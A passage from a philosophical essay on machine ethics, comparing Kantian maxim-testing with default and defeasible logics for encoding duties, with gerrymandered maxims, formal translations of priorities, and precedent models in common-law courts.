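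This gives a plausible result for the guard. Locking up an innocent man to deter thieves treats him merely as a means, so the maxim should mention his innocence but not his cell number. But we have then done most of the moral thinking before running the test. Timmons also says in a footnote that lying always counts against an act, though in special cases it may not be decisive, which is very close to Ross's view of prima facie duties. So anyone who takes the specification approach and follows Timmons on relevance is relying on an idea from the defeat approach.

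Barbara Herman, another Kantian, thinks people learn what is relevant through their upbringing, in the form of what she calls "rules of moral salience". Vaccarino Bremner objects that these rules have little basis in Kant's text. She turns instead to what Kant calls reflective judgment, the ability to form a general concept or principle from a particular case. She argues that people can use it to revise their maxims when they notice something their principles left out.

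Schumski argues that no account of how people recognise what matters morally can supply the descriptions the universal law test needs without making the test superfluous. The guard's case supports her, because once we know that imprisoning an innocent man to deter others wrongs him, there is little point in imagining that everyone does it. Timmons can reply that the test still makes people set aside their own interests, but this is a much smaller role than Kant gave it.

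Schumski's solution is to treat the universal law test itself as Kant's account of moral sensibility. To do so, she rejects the usual assumption that a principle is universal only if it holds for every act of the type it mentions. "Do not lock people up" could then be a universal principle even though it doesn't hold for convicted thieves, so the first two rows of the table need not conflict. This brings Kant closer to the defeat approach, but we would still need to know in which cases the principle holds.

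### Do default rules avoid the problem?

Someone who takes the defeat approach could represent the guard's situation with these rules:

- **Liberty rule:** If an act would lock someone up, don't do it.
- **Sentence rule:** If a court has sentenced someone to prison, lock them up. This rule has priority over the liberty rule.
- **Innocence rule:** If the person is innocent, the sentence rule no longer counts.

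If the guard knows only that he would be locking someone up, he should not do it. If he learns that a court has sentenced the man, he should. If he then learns that the man is innocent, the innocence rule cancels the sentence rule, and the liberty rule applies again. All three descriptions of his act are true, and he can use all of them without deciding which one is his maxim. Each rule also needs fewer distinctions. The liberty rule, for example, mentions neither courts nor innocence.

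Irrelevant descriptions do no harm either. In Anscombe's 1957 example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the Nazis inside. His action can be described as moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. "I move my arm" easily passes the universal law test, so someone who could choose his own description might use it to excuse the poisoning. In a system of default rules, moving one's arm triggers no rule, so it cannot weigh against the duty not to kill.

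On the defeat approach, we therefore don't need to find a single correct description of each act. We still need to know which features matter, because someone has to decide which types of act carry duties and what can defeat them. A programmer who leaves out the innocence rule will get the same wrong verdict as a guard who tests the second maxim. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Timmons quotes, argued that when we decide which features of a situation are morally relevant, "we are already in the moral business", and this applies to writing default rules as well as maxims.

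Rules in default logic also raise the question of how much detail to include. If the liberty rule covers every restriction on movement, another rule must defeat it when a parent shuts the garden gate to keep a toddler off the road. If it covers only prison cells, a kidnapper who uses his cellar does not break it. The programmer can choose a scope in between, but default logic doesn't determine which one.

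Someone must also recognise when a rule applies. Kant held that no further rule could guarantee this, because applying that rule would require another, and so on without end. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, discusses Kant's example of a doctor who has the relevant medical knowledge but can't apply it to a particular patient. Dunn adds that a maxim is general however specifically it is worded. The same is true of a default rule, so both approaches depend on judgement to apply their principles to particular cases.

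Using default rules instead of maxims changes who decides which details are relevant, and when. With maxims, the agent usually decides this while choosing what to do, and may have an interest in the result. With default rules, the programmer who writes them decides it in advance, with less temptation to favour one party but without having seen the case.

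## Which approach can rule out gerrymandered maxims?

An agent with an interest in the verdict can choose a maxim's details to get the verdict they want. Hegel warned in his *Philosophy of Right* that with Kant's test "it is possible to justify any wrong or immoral mode of action". Freyenhagen (2011), in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, separates this charge from two others in the same passage, that no particular duties follow from the test and that it cannot tell real duties from spurious ones. Those two faults would only make the test useless, while approving immoral acts would make it dangerous, because it would give wrongdoers a justification. Sneddon (2011), in *A New Kantian Response to Maxim-Fiddling*, calls designing a maxim to pass the test "maxim-fiddling", and Singh calls the complaint about it the tailoring objection.

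### How a rare condition gets a maxim through

In Singh's example, a man resolves to lie for easy money when his name is John Doe. Suppose the lie is a false promise to repay a $100 loan at 10% interest, and the lender cannot tell which borrowers meet the maxim's condition. Those who meet it never repay, and everyone else repays $110. If q is the share of borrowers who meet the condition, the lender gets back an average of 110 × (1 − q) dollars per loan. This is less than $100 when q exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Lenders then lose money and stop lending, so the false promise no longer gets anyone a loan and the maxim fails.

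The table assumes that one borrower in 100,000 is named John Doe and that births are spread evenly over the year and the week.

| Condition in the maxim | Share of borrowers | Average return on $100 | Does the false promise still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $0 | No |
| I was born on a Monday | 14.3% | $94.29 | No |
| I was born in January | 8.5% | $100.66 | Yes |
| My name is John Doe | 0.001% | $110.00 | Yes |

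The Monday maxim produces a contradiction and the January maxim does not, though nobody thinks that people born in January have a better right to cheat. At 20% interest, the threshold rises to one borrower in six, and the Monday maxim passes too. Korsgaard accepts that practices such as promising survive some violations but not universal ones, and finds it hard to say exactly when a practice exists. A rigged condition can therefore let a maxim pass by keeping violations few enough for the practice to survive.

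The lender's ignorance matters as much as the numbers. On Singh's assumption that people expect each other to act on a universal maxim, a lender who reads "John Doe" on the application would expect a lie and refuse the loan. So the maxim passes only if the borrower can hide his name. He could avoid this problem by choosing a condition that nobody can check, such as a birthmark.

Publicity doesn't help rule out wrongs that don't depend on trust. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010), a philosophical blog post, quotes an example from Parfit's *On What Matters*. Parfit imagines stealing a wallet from a woman who wears white and eats strawberries as she finishes Spinoza's *Ethics*. His maxim is to do exactly this whenever he can. Hardly anyone else will ever have the opportunity, so he loses nothing by willing that everyone act on it.

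### The name in Singh's definitions

Singh says in a footnote that the John Doe maxim passes, but the formal definitions point the other way. In the program, the act varies with the person who does it but the circumstance does not, which has an odd effect when everyone wills the maxim:

1. The circumstance is "my name is John Doe", where "my" refers to one fixed speaker.
2. If everyone wills the maxim, then at every world where that speaker's name is John Doe, everyone tells the lie.
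3. By the convention of trust, nobody believes a falsehood that everyone tells.
4. So the speaker gets no money, and the maxim fails.

The verdict is right, but the reasoning for it is bad. The circumstance is the same for everyone, so no condition can reduce the number of liars. With the convention of trust added, the same reasoning would prohibit lying to Bill, because everyone in the world would be telling him that Sara is out.

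The natural repair is to let the circumstance vary with the person, so that willing a maxim means doing A whenever C is true of oneself. Hooker and Kim write their conditions this way. Then only people with a murderer at the door lie to him, as Korsgaard had in mind. But if the circumstance is being named John Doe, only people with that name lie for easy money, so trust survives and the rigged maxim passes, as the footnote says. Anyone who wants circumstances to limit who acts on a maxim therefore also has to deal with circumstances tailored to let a maxim pass.

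### Olson's logic without circumstances

Olson avoids the problem by leaving circumstances out of maxims. A maxim in this logic has the form For(φ₁, φ₂), which means "I will do φ₁ to achieve φ₂". Karli, who wants to get travel money from Jan by a false promise, has this maxim:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

A substitution turns the maxim into a universal law:

1. Replace the agent, and every individual mentioned in the purpose, with variables that range over everyone.
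2. Replace any other individual mentioned in the act with a variable meaning "someone" or "something".
3. State that everyone who wills the purpose does the act.

For Karli, the result is ∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))], meaning that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Because of the second step, these promises need not all be made to Jan.

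Let M be the maxim of an agent a, UL(M) its universal law, Γ the background facts and ⊥ a contradiction. The permission rule is:

Γ ⊢ Perm(M) if and only if Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥

A maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from the agent's willing both the maxim and its universal law. Under the other rules, an agent who wills something does not will its opposite and also wills whatever follows from it, and an act done for a purpose causes that purpose. Olson adds the default that a maxim is impermissible if one cannot prove it permissible. Despite this default, a machine that knows nothing about promises would permit false ones, because the permission rule makes a maxim provably permissible whenever no contradiction is found.

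The proof against Karli uses three facts:

- **B1:** Someone else also wills to have travel money.
- **B2:** A promise to repay brings in money only if the person who receives it believes it.
- **B3:** People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

If Karli wills the universal law, then by B1 she wills a world in which someone else makes a false promise. By B3 nobody in that world believes promises, and by B2 her promise doesn't bring in money. But in willing her own maxim, she wills that her promise does bring in money.

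Olson gives two further proofs. In one, Karli plans to murder a rival to get a job and keep it. Under the universal law, someone else who wants the job murders Karli, so her method fails. In the other, she plans never to help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Every living person needs someone's help, so if nobody helped, Karli would not be alive and could not will anything. The contradictions about promising and murder yield perfect duties and concern whether the act causes the purpose, while the contradiction about helping yields an imperfect duty and concerns a precondition of willing.

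The definition of obligation makes an act for a purpose obligatory if omitting it for that same purpose is impermissible. Olson therefore derives that Karli must help someone in order to have leisure time. This result is strange because Kant is unlikely to have given leisure as the reason to help.

### What actually keeps John Doe out

Without circumstances, John Doe has nowhere to put "when my name is John Doe". But in the proof about promising, B3 would stop him anyway. It says that a single false promise anywhere destroys all belief in promises to repay, so the share of liars makes no difference. Even the universal law is unnecessary:

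1. In willing her maxim, Karli wills that she makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she therefore wills that nobody believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, she wills that her promise does not bring in money.
4. In willing her maxim, she also wills that it does.

The contradiction arises before we imagine anyone else acting on the maxim, so B3 rules out John Doe's maxim however rarely people would act on it. For the same reason, B3 also rules out the maxim of a parent who falsely promises repayment to raise a kidnapped child's ransom, which leaves no room for justified exceptions.

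Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Suppose B3 said instead that people believe promises unless most of them are false. The universal law would then affect the result, but John could put his condition into his purpose by willing to have travel money as a man named John Doe. Few people have that purpose, so the universal law requires only a few people to make false promises. The substitution replaces individuals with variables but keeps descriptions of them, and the logic doesn't limit which descriptions a purpose may contain.

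### What a maxim without circumstances cannot express

The case for leaving circumstances out of maxims is that purposes can often make the same distinctions. Olson compares two versions of Karli, both of whom cut Jan with a knife. One is murdering Jan, and the other is a surgeon operating with Jan's consent to save her life. The surgeon's maxim passes because cutting still saves lives when everyone does it for that purpose. A system that starts from "do not harm" would forbid the operation until someone added an exception for surgery.

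But Jan's willingness isn't part of the purpose. A surgeon who operates despite a woman's refusal also wants to save her life. Only a description of the act that includes consent can distinguish the two surgeons.

Olson does not write out the surgeon's proof, and the substitution makes trouble for it. Because the purpose mentions Jan, the first step replaces her with a variable that ranges over everyone:

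∀a₁ ∀a₂ [Wills(a₁, LifeSaved(a₂)) → Does(a₁, cut(a₂))]

If everyone who wills that a person's life be saved cuts that person, then Jan's husband, who wants her to live, cuts her too. But surgery saves Jan only if nobody untrained is cutting her at the same time. The surgeon's act therefore no longer achieves its purpose, and the logic forbids the operation for the same reason it forbids murdering a rival. Adding "When I am a surgeon and my patient needs an operation" would have prevented this, but that condition is a circumstance.

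Some exceptions don't change the agent's purpose. If you promised money to the man who collects for a hospital he has invented, and you now refuse to pay, your purpose is to keep your money. Someone who breaks a promise to a real hospital may have the same purpose. Both of you refuse to pay what you promised, so the logic yields the same verdict for both acts unless yours is described as "breaking a promise that the other person obtained by fraud".

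Circumstances that matter therefore tend to move into the description of the act, and an agent can rig that description too. Olson concedes this, giving the example of Karli's murder of Jan redescribed as "destroying a collection of cells". The description is true, and the maxim may pass. The proof against murder relied on the fact that committing murder doesn't secure you a job if someone murders you. No such fact holds for destroying cells, because everyone who wants a job could destroy some cells by peeling a carrot, and Karli's plan would still work.

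This differs from John Doe's move because the new description is broader than the old one. Narrowing the description of the act would not help a cheat. If he makes a false promise in green ink, then under the universal law everyone who wants the money does the same, and lenders learn to distrust promises written in green ink. Olson admits that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, so the logic only reduces the need for it.

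### Filtering the conditions instead

The alternative is to keep circumstances in maxims but filter out the bad ones. Three cases can test such a filter. An opportunist named John Doe would cheat under any name. A crank, also named John Doe, sincerely believes that his name alone entitles him to lie. A householder lies to Bill because Bill is a murderer who thinks nobody knows he is one. A good filter removes the name from the first two maxims but leaves the reference to a murderer in the third.

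| Question about the condition | Opportunist's name | Crank's name | Murderer at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the agent stop doing the act without it? | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| Can others recognise it as a reason? | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Does a moral upbringing teach people to notice it? | Remove | Remove | Keep |
| Is it free of references to particular individuals? | Keep | Keep | Keep |

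**Sincerity.** The opportunist would go on cheating if he changed his name to Richard Roe, so his name is not part of the principle he acts on. His real maxim is to lie whenever it brings in easy money, and that maxim fails the universal law test.

Hooker and Kim turn this idea into a formal requirement. They treat an action as resting on an action plan, C ⇒ A, where C lists the agent's conditions for doing A. The agent must regard each condition as necessary and all of them together as sufficient reason for doing A. The plan must also be as general as the agent's reasoning. If C ⇒ A is the agent's plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not the agent's plan.

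Their example is an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss and uses the siren and lights to get through heavy traffic. That plan is so specific that it would pass the universalization test, since few ambulance drivers are ever in this position and he could get away with it even if they all did the same. But he would also use the siren to collect his children from day care on time. His real reasons are that it is important to be punctual, that he will be late without the siren, and that he can get away with using it. If every driver acted on those reasons, the city would crack down and he could no longer get away with it.

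The requirement of generality excludes C′ only once we know that C is the real plan, and we learn that by considering what the agent would do in other situations. The crank really would stop lying if he changed his name, so the requirement does not exclude his condition. Parfit's thief is a crank of this kind, a "whimsical kleptomaniac" who steals only from women in white who are eating strawberries.

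**Recognisable reasons.** Korsgaard's view rules out the crank's maxim. She understands the universal law test as a test of whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient, by analogy with causes. If one event is sufficient to cause another, it must always cause it. Likewise, if your purpose is a sufficient reason for an act, it must be a sufficient reason for everyone. But a maxim has to contain a reason before that reason can be tested for sufficiency, and a name is not a reason for lying, just as a baby's low weight is not a reason for killing it.

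Someone has to recognise which maxims are gerrymandered, and Korsgaard insists that the test must not rely on an idea of rational willing that already has moral content, since that would make the argument circular. For some cases, we could use a non-moral standard and ask whether the condition helps to explain how the act achieves its goal. Being named John Doe does not help to make a lie profitable, whereas Bill's plan to kill Sara explains why a lie protects her.

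Parfit's own remedy is less careful about circularity. He tests the morally relevant description of an act rather than the agent's maxim. The relevant description of the theft may be that the thief robs someone no richer than himself for his own amusement, and one could not rationally will that everyone do this. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* objects that this remedy presupposes a standard of moral relevance. If the standard has to come first, the universal law test cannot be the most basic principle of morality. A reader commented on the post that Kantians could treat the standard as basic too. That position is consistent, but it concedes that the test cannot exclude rigged maxims by itself.

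**Moral salience.** Herman's rules of moral salience would also exclude both names, because nobody brings up children to think that a person's name affects whether he may lie. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, explains that these rules, unlike prima facie duties, assign no weights and just pick out features that need moral attention. The rules are only as good a filter as the upbringing that taught them. In a society that gives privileges to certain families, people may learn that a surname matters a great deal.

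Sanwoolu suggests that language models could learn to pick out salient facts, and in 2024 tested Google's Gemini on the case of Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first proposed a maxim about wasting energy and judged that it could not be universalized. When Sanwoolu asked for alternatives, Gemini offered one about being unable to afford a better oven and gave a less definite verdict. Both waste and poverty are plausibly relevant, so recognising salient features did not determine which belonged in Harry's maxim.

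R. M. Hare distinguished universal principles from general ones. In a passage that *Hare's Error* quotes, he says that a principle is universal if a universal quantifier governs it and it contains no individual constants (terms for particular individuals). General is the opposite of specific, so "Never kill people" is more general than a version with exceptions for self-defence and judicial execution, but the two are equally universal.

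This filter excludes "when I am this very man, John Doe" but not "when one's name is John Doe", which describes a property that several people can share. If someone objects to the name, the cheat can describe himself by his birthmark and date of birth instead. The resulting principle is universal in Hare's sense even if only one person ever fits it. Olson's substitution does the same job as Hare's requirement and has the same gap.

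### Conditions that are sincere and relevant

Some suspicious conditions pass every filter in the table. One is the condition in the maxim "when lenders still trust borrowers, I will promise falsely to get money". It is sincere, since the promise would be pointless without that trust, and it clearly affects whether the promise works. The maxim might seem to pass as well, because someone following it would never lie in vain.

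Hooker and Kim can deal with this one. Where ◇ means that the agent a can rationally believe something and P means that it is physically possible, they require of any action plan that:

◇P(C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)))

The agent must be able to believe that, if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way, those reasons would still apply and the agent would still act on them. One example is a shopper who steals a watch because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone stole watches for those reasons, the shop would install locks and cameras, and he could no longer get away with it. Similarly, if everyone short of money lied whenever lenders trusted borrowers, that trust would not last, so the maxim's condition would no longer be true.

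A harder case is a man who makes false promises only to lenders too forgetful to remember the loan. He would not try it on anyone else, and the lender's poor memory explains why the deception works. If nobody else checks these lenders' accounts, they would keep lending however many people cheated them, because they would forget each time. The maxim therefore passes the practical version of the test, and it has no irrelevant condition for a filter to remove.

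Rigging is therefore only one source of false positives. Sneddon argues that the existing replies to maxim-fiddling are unsatisfactory, but that Kant's first two formulas, the universal law and the requirement to treat humanity as an end, can together provide a better one. The second formula seems to settle these cases, because neither the forgetful lender nor John Doe's lender can agree to what the borrower is doing to him, regardless of the borrower's name or the lender's memory. A programmer would then have to implement a second test, which is harder to state formally.

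### John Doe among the default rules

Someone who takes the defeat approach can rig a system too. Let B mean that you need a loan you can't repay, L that you promise to repay it anyway, and J that your name is John Doe. In Horty's notation, a dishonest programmer might write:

- **Honesty rule:** B → ¬L. If you can't repay a loan, don't promise to.
- **Name rule:** J → Out(honesty rule). If your name is John Doe, the honesty rule no longer counts. This rule has the highest priority.

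The facts B and J trigger the name rule. No other rule contradicts or outranks it, so it is binding, and it excludes the honesty rule. The only acceptable scenario contains the name rule alone. Since ¬L does not follow, John Doe has no duty to refrain from the false promise. Adding a third rule, J → L, would give him a duty to make that promise.

No default logic forbids the name rule, because it has the same form as the fraud rule that released you from your promise to the hospital swindler, F → Out(payment rule). Whether a rule is triggered, conflicted or defeated depends on which statements follow from which and on the priorities, so every derivation remains valid if "obtained by fraud" is replaced with "named John Doe" throughout. A logic that rejected the name rule because of its form would have to reject the fraud rule as well. Reiter's logic is equally permissive, since any statement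 can serve as a prerequisite.

The specification approach is better at ruling out gerrymandered maxims. The universal law test considers what would happen if everyone acted on a maxim, so it catches at least the clumsier ones, such as the maxim about being born on a Monday. The defeat approach has no such check unless someone adds one. A programmer could apply the test to each exception as if it were a maxim, but the name rule would then pass for the usual reason, that few people have the name.

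The filters don't all work equally well for rule bases. Testing for sincerity makes little sense, because every machine is in the same position as the crank. If it has the name rule, it really will refuse to excuse people with other names. Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the human programmer as the agent and requiring that the programmer could ethically put the rule into the machine. We can then ask whether the programmer would write the same exception for Richard Roe. If the programmer would do it for anyone who paid, payment is the real condition. If all programmers sold exceptions this way, lenders would stop trusting the machines' promises. But if a program learned the name rule from cases, as the Andersons' system learns its principles, there may be no person whose reasons we could examine.

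Part of Korsgaard's filter applies directly to default rules. Horty treats the premise of a default rule as a reason, so anyone who writes the name rule claims that a name is a reason to set honesty aside. Deception explains why fraud cancels a promise, but nobody has a similar explanation for why a name would set honesty aside. Korsgaard's demand that a reason be sufficient in every case does not apply, because the premise of a default rule supports its conclusion only if nothing defeats it.

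A programmer can implement Herman's idea by listing the features that rules may mention, such as harm, consent and fraud, and having the computer reject any rule that uses others. Names could still appear among the facts, which have to record who promised what to whom. The same program could enforce Hare's ban on individual constants. Restricting vocabulary this way has two drawbacks. Listed features may combine to pick out one person, and a justified exception that depends on an unlisted feature cannot be added until someone extends the list.

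Rigged conditions are also fairly easy to look for. A tester can change one detail of a case and see whether the verdict changes. If it changes when John Doe becomes Richard Roe, whoever is responsible for the rule has to explain why the name matters. The verdict also changes when the murderer at the door becomes a postman, but the reason for that is obvious. This test works on a list of maxims as well as on default rules, but it finds only rigged conditions that depend on details the tester thinks to change.

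## Can defeasible duties be rewritten as rules with built-in exceptions?

One law requires courts to punish anyone who intentionally kills a person, and another forbids them to punish minors. A minor has intentionally killed someone. Wright takes this case from a 1991 article by the logician and legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón. Let k mean that the accused killed someone, m that she is a minor, and p that the court punishes her. With O for "the court has a duty", the two laws are k → Op and m → O¬p. Together they require the court both to punish her and not to. The court can resolve the conflict in these ways:

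- **Qualify the homicide law:** (k ∧ ¬m) → Op. Punish killers who are not minors.
- **Qualify the law on minors:** (m ∧ ¬k) → O¬p. Do not punish minors who have not killed.
- **Rank the laws:** Leave both as they are and give one of them priority.

The specification approach adds a condition to one of the laws, and the defeat approach ranks the laws. The court spares the minor whether it qualifies the homicide law or ranks the law on minors higher, so it is natural to suspect that the two approaches are only different notations for the same thing.

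Defeasible duties and rules with built-in exceptions give different results when information is missing. Suppose nobody knows how old a killer is. A homicide law with a built-in exception for minors yields no verdict until someone establishes that she is an adult. If the court keeps the homicide law general and ranks the law on minors above it, the court punishes her unless someone shows that she is a minor. You can get the same result from the law with the built-in exception by reading "not a minor" as "nobody has shown that she is a minor". But that reading makes the reasoning nonmonotonic, because new evidence, such as a birth certificate, can now remove the verdict.

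### Showing a machine's conflicts to an authority

In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, one conflict between duties produces a duty to do everything:

1. The court has a duty to punish and a duty not to punish: Op and O¬p.
2. Duties combine, so O(p ∧ ¬p).
3. A contradiction entails every statement, including any q you like.
4. Anyone with a duty to do something has a duty to do whatever it entails, so Oq.

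Some logicians avoid this by weakening the principle used in line 2 or line 4. Suppose punishment always means prison. One of these weaker logics still yields both Op and O¬p but no longer yields a duty to imprison the minor. Wright objects that such logics block inferences just when the court needs an answer, since it still has to decide whether to imprison her.

Wright reads Kant's claim that duties cannot conflict as a demand on legislation. Actual laws can conflict. For example, one law might require drivers to stop at stop signs and another forbid them to stop in front of military bases. The two conflict if a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. On Kant's philosophy of law, people who disagree about their rights need a legitimate public authority to settle the dispute, and nobody may rightfully use force on either side until it does. Wright therefore wants a machine's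 logic to expose such conflicts and require a decision. The argument covers only enforceable laws, and not cases like promising the same evening to two friends, which no court will decide.

To implement this, Wright uses answer set programming, in which "not" before a statement means that the program cannot derive it. An answer set is a set of conclusions that passes a guess-and-check test much like the one for an extension in Reiter's default logic. Wright tries several ways of writing the two laws:

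| How the laws end | Answer sets | Verdicts on the minor who killed |
|---|---|---|
| "Punish killers unless they are minors" and "spare minors unless they are killers" | 1 | None |
| "Punish killers unless you should not" and "spare minors unless you should punish them" | 2 | Punish, or spare |
| Both end "unless this law is qualified" | 3 | Punish, spare, or none |
| Both end "unless this law is qualified", and the program must give a ruling | 2 | Punish, or spare |

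The first row shows a danger in writing exceptions into rules one at a time. The minor falls under both exceptions, so neither law applies to her. The second row shows the conflict but not which law was defeated. Wright therefore prefers the last row, where each answer set identifies the law that the court would have to qualify. Requiring a ruling removes the answer set in which both laws are defeated, because it would leave the case undecided.

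Nothing in the program favours either of the two remaining answer sets, so somebody with authority has to choose. In Wright's example of self-defence, one rule forbids murder, and another permits force by someone who was attacked and tried to retreat. If that person intentionally shoots and kills the attacker, both rules apply, and the program returns one answer set that forbids the shooting and one that permits it. Criminal law settled this conflict long ago, so Wright writes "unless in self-defence" into the murder rule, which leaves only the answer set that permits the shooting. The rule keeps its general clause, "unless qualified", so courts can later consider other defences, such as necessity or insanity. Wright thus uses the defeat approach to find conflicts and the specification approach to record how people resolved them.

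### How to remove the priorities

Wright adds exceptions by hand after each decision. In *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, Antoniou, Billington and colleagues give a mechanical procedure that replaces every priority with ordinary rules. Defeasible logic is a relative of default logic designed to be easy to run on a computer. If two applicable rules support opposite conclusions and neither rule has priority, neither conclusion follows.

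In this logic a priority has an effect only between rules whose conclusions directly contradict each other. For Hart's promise case, the care rule therefore has to conclude that you do not visit:

- **Promise rule:** P ⇒ V. If you promised to visit, visit.
- **Care rule:** I ⇒ ¬V. If someone is dangerously ill and would otherwise go without care, do not visit.
- **Priority:** promise < care.

The translation introduces a new statement, inf(r), for each rule r, meaning that a stronger rule overrules r. It splits every rule into two steps and turns the priority into a rule of its own:

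1. P ⇒ ¬inf(promise)
2. ¬inf(promise) ⇒ V
3. I ⇒ ¬inf(care)
4. ¬inf(care) ⇒ ¬V
5. ¬inf(care) ⇒ inf(promise)

None of these five rules has priority over another. Suppose you know only that you made the promise. Rule 1 then yields ¬inf(promise), since rule 5 could conflict with it only if somebody were ill. Rule 2 yields V, so you should go.

When you learn about the illness, the reasoning changes as follows:

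- Rule 3 yields ¬inf(care), because no rule supports inf(care).
- Rule 5 now supports inf(promise), while rule 1 still supports ¬inf(promise). Neither has priority, so neither conclusion follows.
- Without ¬inf(promise), rule 2 does not apply, and nothing supports V.
- Rule 4 yields ¬V, so you should not go.

The deadlock between rules 1 and 5 has the same effect as the priority did.

The full translation contains each of these rules twice, once with a statement inf⁺(r) and once with inf⁻(r). It needs both because defeasible logic also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot support one. "If an animal is heavy, it might not be able to fly" is a defeater, since being heavy doesn't show that an animal cannot fly. Nor can a defeater protect a conclusion by overruling the rules against it. The translation therefore records separately whether any rule, including a defeater, overrules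 r and whether a rule other than a defeater does.

The translation turns each defeasible rule into four rules and each priority into two. Suppose ten rules can override your duty to keep a promise. You start with 11 defeasible rules and 10 priorities, and the translation gives you 11 × 4 + 10 × 2 = 64 rules. If the original contains no defeaters, the two copies of the translated rules behave identically, so you could drop one and keep 32 rules.

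Antoniou and colleagues prove that the translated rules yield the same conclusions as the originals, at least about statements in the original vocabulary. The proof assumes that the priorities contain no cycles and rank only rules with opposite conclusions. In that sense, priorities add no expressive power to defeasible logic. Antoniou and colleagues acknowledge that priorities let people state information more naturally, and a set of 64 rules about inf⁺ and inf⁻ is indeed hard to read.

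The translation also handles cases that a simple "unless" clause would get wrong. In one of their examples, a platypus is a monotreme and has fur, which each support calling it a mammal, but it also lays eggs and has a bill, which each count against. The monotreme rule outranks the egg rule, and the fur rule outranks the bill rule, but there are no other priorities. Together the two rules in favour defeat both rules against, though neither does so alone, so in defeasible logic it follows that the platypus is a mammal. If you replaced the priorities with an "unless" clause in each rule, listing the opponents it doesn't outrank, the bill would block the monotreme rule, the eggs would block the fur rule, and you could conclude nothing. The translation avoids this because it disables each opponent separately.

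However, if P ⇒ V and I ⇒ ¬V stay as they are and both apply with no priority between them, they block each other, and adding more defeasible rules will not break the tie. Replacing the priority therefore requires changing both rules so that something can stop them from applying. In this respect, removing a priority resembles writing an exception into a rule.

### Why the translated rules are still defeasible

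The theorem shows that the priorities can be removed, but the reasoning remains nonmonotonic. A correct translation must yield V from P alone but not from P and I together, which no monotonic system can do. Antoniou and colleagues also prove that no correct translation can replace defeasible rules with strict ones. Conclusions drawn from strict rules are definite, whereas the conclusion of "if you promised, visit" holds only if nothing defeats it.

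The 64 rules are therefore not what the specification approach is looking for. If I₁ to I₁₀ are the ten overriding circumstances, exceptionless rules would look like this:

- (P ∧ ¬I₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬I₁₀) → V
- I₁ → ¬V, and likewise for each of the other nine circumstances

There are only 11 of these rules. If you know whether each of the ten circumstances holds, the 11 rules lead to the same conclusion about visiting as the 64 do. If you know of the promise but have no information about I₇, and none of the other nine circumstances holds, the strict rules don't settle whether you should visit, but under the defeasible ones you should still go.

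| Form | Rules | Priorities | What you must know to conclude that you should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible rules with priorities | 11 | 10 | That you promised |
| Defeasible rules after translation | 64 | 0 | That you promised |
| Strict rules with exceptions | 11 | 0 | That you promised, and that none of the ten circumstances holds |

A defeasible duty can therefore be rewritten as a set of strict rules with built-in exceptions, but only for someone who always has complete information about those exceptions. Otherwise the rewritten rules need a clause such as "unless you can show that someone is ill", which means they are still default rules.

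### Courts that refine rules and courts that rank reasons

Ethics rarely gives anyone a complete set of rules to translate. People usually meet hard cases one at a time and try to be consistent with what they decided before. Courts in common-law countries such as England do this officially. They have to follow precedents, but they may distinguish a precedent, which means deciding differently because the new case differs in a relevant way. This can be described in two ways:

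- **Refining rules:** Each decision lays down a rule. A later court may add an exception, provided that the narrower rule still gives the same result in the earlier cases that relied on it.
- **Ranking reasons:** Each decision ranks the court's stated reason above the reasons that the losing side had in that case. A later court may add to this ranking but may not contradict it.

Horty proved in *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law* (2015) that these two models are equivalent. They permit the same decisions in a new case, whether a court refines rules or ranks reasons. Horty prefers the second description, in which courts gradually build a shared priority ordering of reasons. Horty's 2025 book develops this account and also applies it to exceptions to general rules.

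An example from Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, shows how the models agree. In the first case, an airline refused to let a passenger board with his pet crocodile. The crocodile was on a leash or in a cage, but the court ruled for the airline because the animal posed a safety or hygiene risk. In the second case, the animal is a dog that is also restrained and also poses a risk, but it is the passenger's assistance animal. The table compares two reasons the court might give for ruling in favour of the dog's owner.

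| Reason for the ruling | Refining the first rule | Ranking the reasons | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dog is an assistance animal | "Airlines may refuse risky animals unless they are assistance animals" still keeps the crocodile off the plane | Assistance outranks risk, which is new but consistent | Yes |
| The dog is restrained | "Airlines may refuse risky animals unless they are restrained" would let the crocodile on board | Restraint outranks risk, which contradicts the first case | No |

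The reason the models always agree is easy to see with a single precedent. We can write the earlier case as ⟨X, R, s⟩, where X is the set of relevant facts, R is the reason the court gave and s is the winning side. A new case also contains R, but the court wants to rule for the other side because of a reason U.

1. A court that refines rules adds "unless U" to the old rule. The narrower rule still gives the old result if, and only if, U was not fully present in X.
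2. The old decision ranks R above every reason for the losing side that was fully present in X. The new decision would rank U above R.
3. These rankings contradict each other if, and only if, U was fully present in X.
4. So both models forbid the new decision in exactly the same circumstances.

If there are several precedents, the court makes the same comparison with each one.

This is the strongest evidence that the specification and defeat approaches can amount to the same thing in practice. Someone who keeps adding exceptions to "keep your promises" and someone who keeps ranking other reasons above promises are equally free to decide new cases, as long as both respect their earlier decisions. But the equivalence concerns only consistency with those decisions. Neither model implies that the court should rule for the passenger with the assistance dog. Under both, the court could also rule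 for her because her name is Jane Doe, if that counted as a reason and the first passenger had a different name.

### Excluding reasons and reinterpreting precedents

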